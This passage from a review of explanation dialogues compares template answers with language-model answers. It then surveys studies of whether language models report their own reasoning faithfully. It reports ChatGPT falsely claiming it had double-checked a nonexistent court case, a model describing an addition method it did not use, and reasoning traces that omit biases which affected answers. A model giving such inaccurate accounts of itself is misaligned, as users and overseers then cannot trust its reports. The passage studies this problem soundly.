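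General knowledge also drew people's attention away from the model. When it was available, people asked what would change the prediction in 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 71 per cent when it was not. Feustel and colleagues suggested that one kind of explanation may replace the other. Their design probably encouraged this, because the system offered general knowledge first and suggested changes to the input only if it had none. Those suggestions would have been more useful for exposing a reversed model, because a user who learned that lower savings would lead to approval would have had a good reason to object.

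### The missing comparison

None of these experiments ran the same dialogue on hand-written and learned rules, and their results can't be combined to fill the gap. With the Covid system, 88 per cent of dialogue users found the difference. In the conversations about decision trees, 87 per cent ended in acceptance. The numbers are nearly identical, but one measures whether people located a disagreement and the other whether they agreed. The experiments also differ in most other respects:

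| Experiment | Rules cited in the dialogue | Compared with | Were any conclusions wrong? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Hand-written | Proof tree | The system sometimes lacked a fact or rule | Finding the difference |
| Stepin and colleagues | Induced | Nothing | No | Requests and acceptance |
| Mindlin and colleagues | None from the model | Report with the same content | Not analysed separately | Predicting the model |
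| Feustel and colleagues | None from the model | Dialogue without general knowledge | Yes, from the reversed models | Agreement and plausibility |

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers still mostly evaluate explanations as single, fixed outputs. They want studies to consider how a conversation develops, including its timing, its tone and how likeable the system seems. These factors probably affect whether people keep asking questions, but using them to measure success could favour dialogues that people like over dialogues that help them. Xu's participants preferred the dialogue even though it did not help them find more differences when they had a real tree, and Mindlin's gave their lowest ratings to the answers that the best performers had used most. Mathur and Desai describe a similar risk in one of their scenarios, where a traveller is happy with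 the reason an AI assistant gives for a recommendation but cannot tell whether that reason actually influenced the recommendation.

A direct comparison of hand-written and learned rules needs a task with known rules, such as the fictional hospital-visit benefit that Steging and colleagues used to test neural networks. One version of the system could apply the six official conditions, and another the rules extracted from a network trained on earlier decisions. Both would use the same dialogue, and further groups would read the same rules without a dialogue. Participants would decide whether to accept each conclusion. Half of the conclusions would be wrong, so anyone who accepted them all would score only 50 per cent.

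The hand-written and learned rules would probably differ in length and wording as well as origin. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers could pick a condition that the extraction algorithm recovered exactly, such as the £3,000 capital limit. They could truthfully tell one group that the condition comes from the regulation and another that an algorithm found it in past cases. Some participants should also be given the regulation. If they catch errors in the learned rules that the others miss, they learned from the dialogue what the system did but needed the regulation to know that it was wrong.

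## Tests of language models as explainers

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer almost any question in fluent sentences. In an explanation dialogue, developers can use one to phrase an answer that another program has computed, and anyone can then check the sentence against the computation. Developers can also ask a language model about its own behaviour, which nobody wrote rules for.

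In a 2025 test of the first use, experts rated a language model's answers as more useful but less accurate than template answers, while lay people rated the two about equally accurate. In experiments on the second use, some models produced accurate reports, while others that made nearly the same choices produced very poor ones.

### A language model that only translates the question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, gave the language model a small part. Their system, TalkToModel, answers questions about a trained model in three stages:

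1. A language model translates the user's question into a query with operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict".
2. An ordinary program runs the query on the data and the trained model.
3. The system inserts the results into a fixed sentence template.

In one example, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30 and how the predictions would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The program selects these patients, collects the predictions, adds 10 to each index and collects the predictions again. The answer is that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent.

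Slack and colleagues chose templates because a neural text generator might invent information. A template for Rule B (a temperature above 37.5 and contact predict a positive test) would always give both conditions, and it could not change 37.5 to 38 or add a reason that the rule base doesn't contain. But a template reproduces whatever the program puts into it, as in the case of the thyroid patient with the "medium" hormone level. TalkToModel estimates which features matter by changing the input and observing the predictions, and its templates present poor estimates in the same way as good ones.

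Templates also can't prevent the system from misreading the question. The best language model produced exactly the right query for 77 per cent of test questions about diabetes, 66 per cent about reoffending and 64 per cent about credit. For questions that needed a combination of operations missing from the training data, the figures fell to 51, 24 and 45 per cent. The system allows only grammatical queries, so a misreading can produce a correct answer to the wrong question instead of an error message. TalkToModel's templates offer some protection because they restate the group they describe, such as "data with age greater than 30". A user who had asked about men over 30 could notice that the answer doesn't mention men.

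These figures don't show how often users were misled, because the test required an exact match with the intended query. Healthcare workers correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66 per cent of those they completed with a point-and-click dashboard.

TalkToModel can also tell users when the model is likely to be wrong, which users of the decision-tree dialogue wanted to know. For patients over 30, it learned a rule that the diabetes model is wrong if body mass index is at most 26.95 and glucose is above 180.5. The answer includes the fact that the rule held for 100 per cent of two patients, so a user can see how weak the evidence is.

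Some other systems give the language model more to do. One of them, XAgent, instructs a language model not to alter the facts when it words an explanation, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* by Feustel, Rach and colleagues. Their own 2025 study tested answers written under a similar instruction.

### Template answers against language-model answers

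The study reused conversations from the group's experiment on credit and diabetes, in which people questioned random forests and received template answers. Feustel and colleagues selected 20 of the users' questions, five for each of four kinds of explanation: which features mattered, what change would reverse the prediction, which past cases were similar, and what general knowledge supports or challenges the decision. For each question, they gave a language model the person's data, the prediction, the content of the explanation and any earlier conversation. They told it to use only this information and to invent nothing. (The paper names the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.)

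Nine experts in AI and 11 lay people then compared the new answers with the original ones. They rated both from 1 to 5:

| | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Lay people, template | Lay people, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the dialogue | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Believable | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Useful | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factually correct | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

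Every difference between the template and the language model was statistically significant except in lay people's ratings of factual correctness (p = 0.42). Feustel and colleagues write that lay people found the language model more accurate, but the 0.2 difference in ratings could easily be due to chance.

The experts saw the largest problem in answers about which features mattered, where factual correctness fell from 4.55 for templates to 2.35 for the language model. The original system showed these results as a bar chart, and the researchers had flipped its axis so that bars pointing up always meant a good outcome for the user. The prompt explained this, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention for such charts instead. It could then describe a feature that counted in someone's favour as one that counted against them.

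For changes that would reverse a prediction, the rating fell from 4.49 to 3.68. The language model sometimes added an unstated assumption or left out an essential condition. With Rule B, it would leave out a condition if it told the person in record 8 (temperature 38.4, no contact, predicted negative) only that a temperature above 37.5 leads to a positive test. The rating for answers about similar cases fell less, from 4.60 to 4.20. For general knowledge, the ratings did not differ significantly, probably because the prompt already contained the finished argument and the language model only had to rephrase it. A rule such as Rule B is also a short text, so a language model would probably handle it better than a chart, but the study didn't test this.

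The ratings can't be converted into error rates, because an average of 3.82 could mean that many answers were slightly doubtful or that a few were badly wrong. The experts also hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, even though the researchers calculated it from the three experts who agreed most. Agreement was higher for answers about features, at 0.30, but the experts gave 20 ratings of five such answers, and a technical fault prevented some participants from seeing the charts. The fall to 2.35 is therefore good evidence that those five answers contained mistakes, but weak evidence of how often language models make them.

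In the research group's earlier experiment, a user who asked about the duration of a loan received a template answer about larger amounts. A language model can address the question the user asked, which may explain why both groups found its answers more useful. But lay people preferred its answers about features even when those contained factual errors, so good wording can keep users from noticing a mistake.

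It can also hide where a reason came from, as Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explanations can. If a language model phrases Rule B as "The test will probably be positive because this person has a fever and was exposed to the infection", it adds medical reasons that the algorithm never used. A developer could display the original rule below the sentence and have a program check that the sentence includes every condition and number. This would catch a missing condition but not an added reason.

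### A correct method that the model didn't use

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no original rule to display. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) distinguishes AI systems that developers explain through an interface from language models that explain themselves. To warn about the second kind, he recounts how lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to find court cases for a lawsuit against an airline. One of the cases it gave them did not exist, but when they asked whether that case was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that legal databases contained the case.

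*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a less obvious failure. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got this result, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The model combined these results to get 95.

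The model's explanation shows why 95 is correct, since anyone who follows the steps will get that result. It is wrong only about how the model reached it. The model could have learned the schoolbook description from texts in which people explain addition, and a separate way of adding from predicting the results of sums. (The researchers traced the computation with the help of a simplified replacement for the model, so their account raises a question of fidelity too, as extracted rules do.)

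Berman argues that such explanations are unreliable because a language model produces its text piece by piece without keeping track of the inferences behind a claim. If a user later asks for the reasons, the model constructs plausible ones. Having the model write out its reasoning before the answer doesn't fully solve this. Berman cites experiments in which stereotypes about race or gender affected a model's answers but never appeared in its written reasoning. He also cites experiments in which researchers altered the reasoning and the conclusion sometimes stayed the same.

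This argument accounts for false explanations, but it doesn't rule out accurate ones. To measure how often a model's account of itself is right, researchers need to know the true answer. They can train a particular habit or preference into a model and then ask about it.

### Reports about trained-in preferences

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky bets, without any text that described it. When they asked a model trained on risky bets about its attitude to risk in a new conversation, it answered "risk-seeking".

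*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with freely available models. Models trained on risky choices answered all the test questions about themselves correctly, and those trained on computer code with security flaws answered 82 to 85 per cent correctly. A model trained to get people to say a secret word without using it answered between 56 and 72 per cent of questions about the word correctly. Guessing probably explains little of the result, although many questions allowed only two answers, such as "secure" or "insecure". When the researchers transferred the internal change caused by one kind of training to questions about another, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers were correct.

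One word such as "risky" is a very coarse explanation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports that were closer to the detail of a rule. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. Every option has five attributes, and each character gives each attribute a random weight wᵢ between −100 and +100. With the attribute values xᵢ adjusted to a common scale, the character chooses the option with the higher score:

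score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Suppose only two of Macbeth's weights matter, +60 for floor area and −100 for ceiling height. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A has a floor area of 0.5 and a ceiling height of 0.2, so it scores 60 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.2 = 10. Flat B has a floor area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.6, so it scores 60 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.6 = −6. Macbeth chooses flat A because its ceilings are lower, a reason that would be hard to guess from common sense.

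The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models actually applied. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. These conversations did not include the models' earlier choices, so the models could not infer the answer from them.

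| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained in. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.8.

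These results are evidence against the idea that language models can only make up reasons after the fact. But if both sets of weights followed bell curves around zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the report got the direction of a preference wrong for about one attribute in three (arccos(0.54)/π ≈ 0.32). At 0.75, it would be wrong for nearly one in four. A user who asked Macbeth's model about ceilings could easily be told, wrongly, that it prefers high ones. These error rates are only a rough guide, because the real weights did not follow bell curves.

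### Similar choices with different reports

A model can learn a preference well before it can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and tested them at several points during training. At an early point, the largest model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. After three times as much training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

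Both versions would seem competent to a user who looked only at their choices. Both would also answer "why?" with five numbers, but one version's numbers would be largely useless. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately. Two of them gave reports that correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the network. They measured which of the added weights mattered when a model made choices and which mattered when it reported its preferences. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. The scores of the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't establish whether a particular model reports accurately. The researchers had built all the accurate models on the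 later version of the network and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference could partly reflect the amount of training.

Such a test would be valuable for explanation dialogues because nobody needs to know the right answer to run it. Without it, a developer can trust a model's reports only about behaviour that somebody has already measured, and the developer could answer the user's questions about that behaviour directly from the measurements.

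### A rule that training makes hard to name

Some training can make a model follow a rule but become worse at stating it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another received a higher reward for using fewer of them.

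| | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists without any of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one that a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The second row comes from asking about each dish which ingredients a traditional chef would use but the model would avoid. Few dishes contain all five, so even a perfect report would average less than 5, though still far more than 0.16.

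The last row suggests that reporting failed because the reward penalised the word "garlic" wherever it appeared. The model learned to avoid the word even when describing what other people cook, and stating the rule would have required words it had learned to leave out. Twenty training examples that listed the banned ingredients did not restore its ability to state the rule.

Agarwal concludes that the model is impaired only at listing its rule on request, because its statements about what it would use in a dish predicted its recipes for 87.8 per cent of ingredients. But this figure seems to come from a different model. The recipes in that test left out garlic for only 19 per cent of dishes, whereas the trained model leaves out all five ingredients, including garlic, for about 90 per cent. The test therefore doesn't show that the trained model could report its rule in some other way.

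A hand-written rule base doesn't have this problem, because the system displays the same rule it applies. In a language model, the training that produces a behaviour can improve the model's description of that behaviour, make it worse or leave it unchanged.

### A stored description or a look inside

Even an accurate report doesn't show that a model examined its own decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) counts a report as introspection only if it depends on internal states that nobody could infer from the input and the model represents something about those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would be right every time without introspecting in this sense.

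Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels computed from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better. Plunkett and colleagues had ruled out this shortcut by using random weights, but they concede that training on choices may also have taught models to give matching reports without looking inward. The results by Bozoukov and colleagues fit that explanation. Adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the accurate self-descriptions, and the same shift may favour both risky bets and the word "risky". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar finding as evidence for an introspective mechanism, though the finding is compatible with both views.

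The difference matters to a user when the model changes. A stored description can become outdated, as the sentence in MYCIN's JUSTIFICATION field did if somebody edited the rule but not the text. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed, and that they outperformed other models trained on the same data. But the early Qwen3 model's choices changed long before its reports reflected the change. Developers should therefore retest the reports after every round of training.

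Dialogue systems can also answer many questions without relying on a model's reports about itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a particular change to a prompt would change their answer. Models made systematic mistakes even on simple questions of this kind. Training improved their overall performance, but the improvement did not consistently come from access to their own decision process. A dialogue system can answer these "what if" questions by rerunning the model with the changed prompt, as it can rerun a decision tree, but each answer covers only one case.

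### Rules that an expert approves

Language models can also help write rules. In *Explanatory Dialogues with Active Learning for Rule-based Expertise*, Yao, González-Vélez and Croitoru (2024) combined them with an explanatory dialogue and active learning, in which a program selects the questions whose answers will help it most. Their system helps experts validate rules in their field and can store the result in RuleML, a format that other programs can read. They tried it on planning the curriculum of a European master's programme in digital skills. They report that the approach is feasible and makes the work easier, but these findings do not show whether the rules are correct.

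Rules that a language model proposes and an expert approves are hard to classify as hand-written or learned. Suppose a model proposes that students without programming experience must take an introductory course, and an expert approves the rule. The rule base would list the expert as the rule's author, and a user could ask the expert for reasons. But the rule came from a network trained on text, and the expert may have approved it only because it sounded plausible, a risk Bloomfield warned about with induced rules. If the expert added an exemption for students with a mathematics degree and explained why, the expert would be the real author of that exemption.

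A developer could record who or what proposed each rule, what the expert changed and which reasons the expert gave. The system should collect those reasons before it shows the expert any written by the language model. Otherwise the expert may accept the model's justification because it is fluent, and users who later ask "why?" will receive it under the expert's name.
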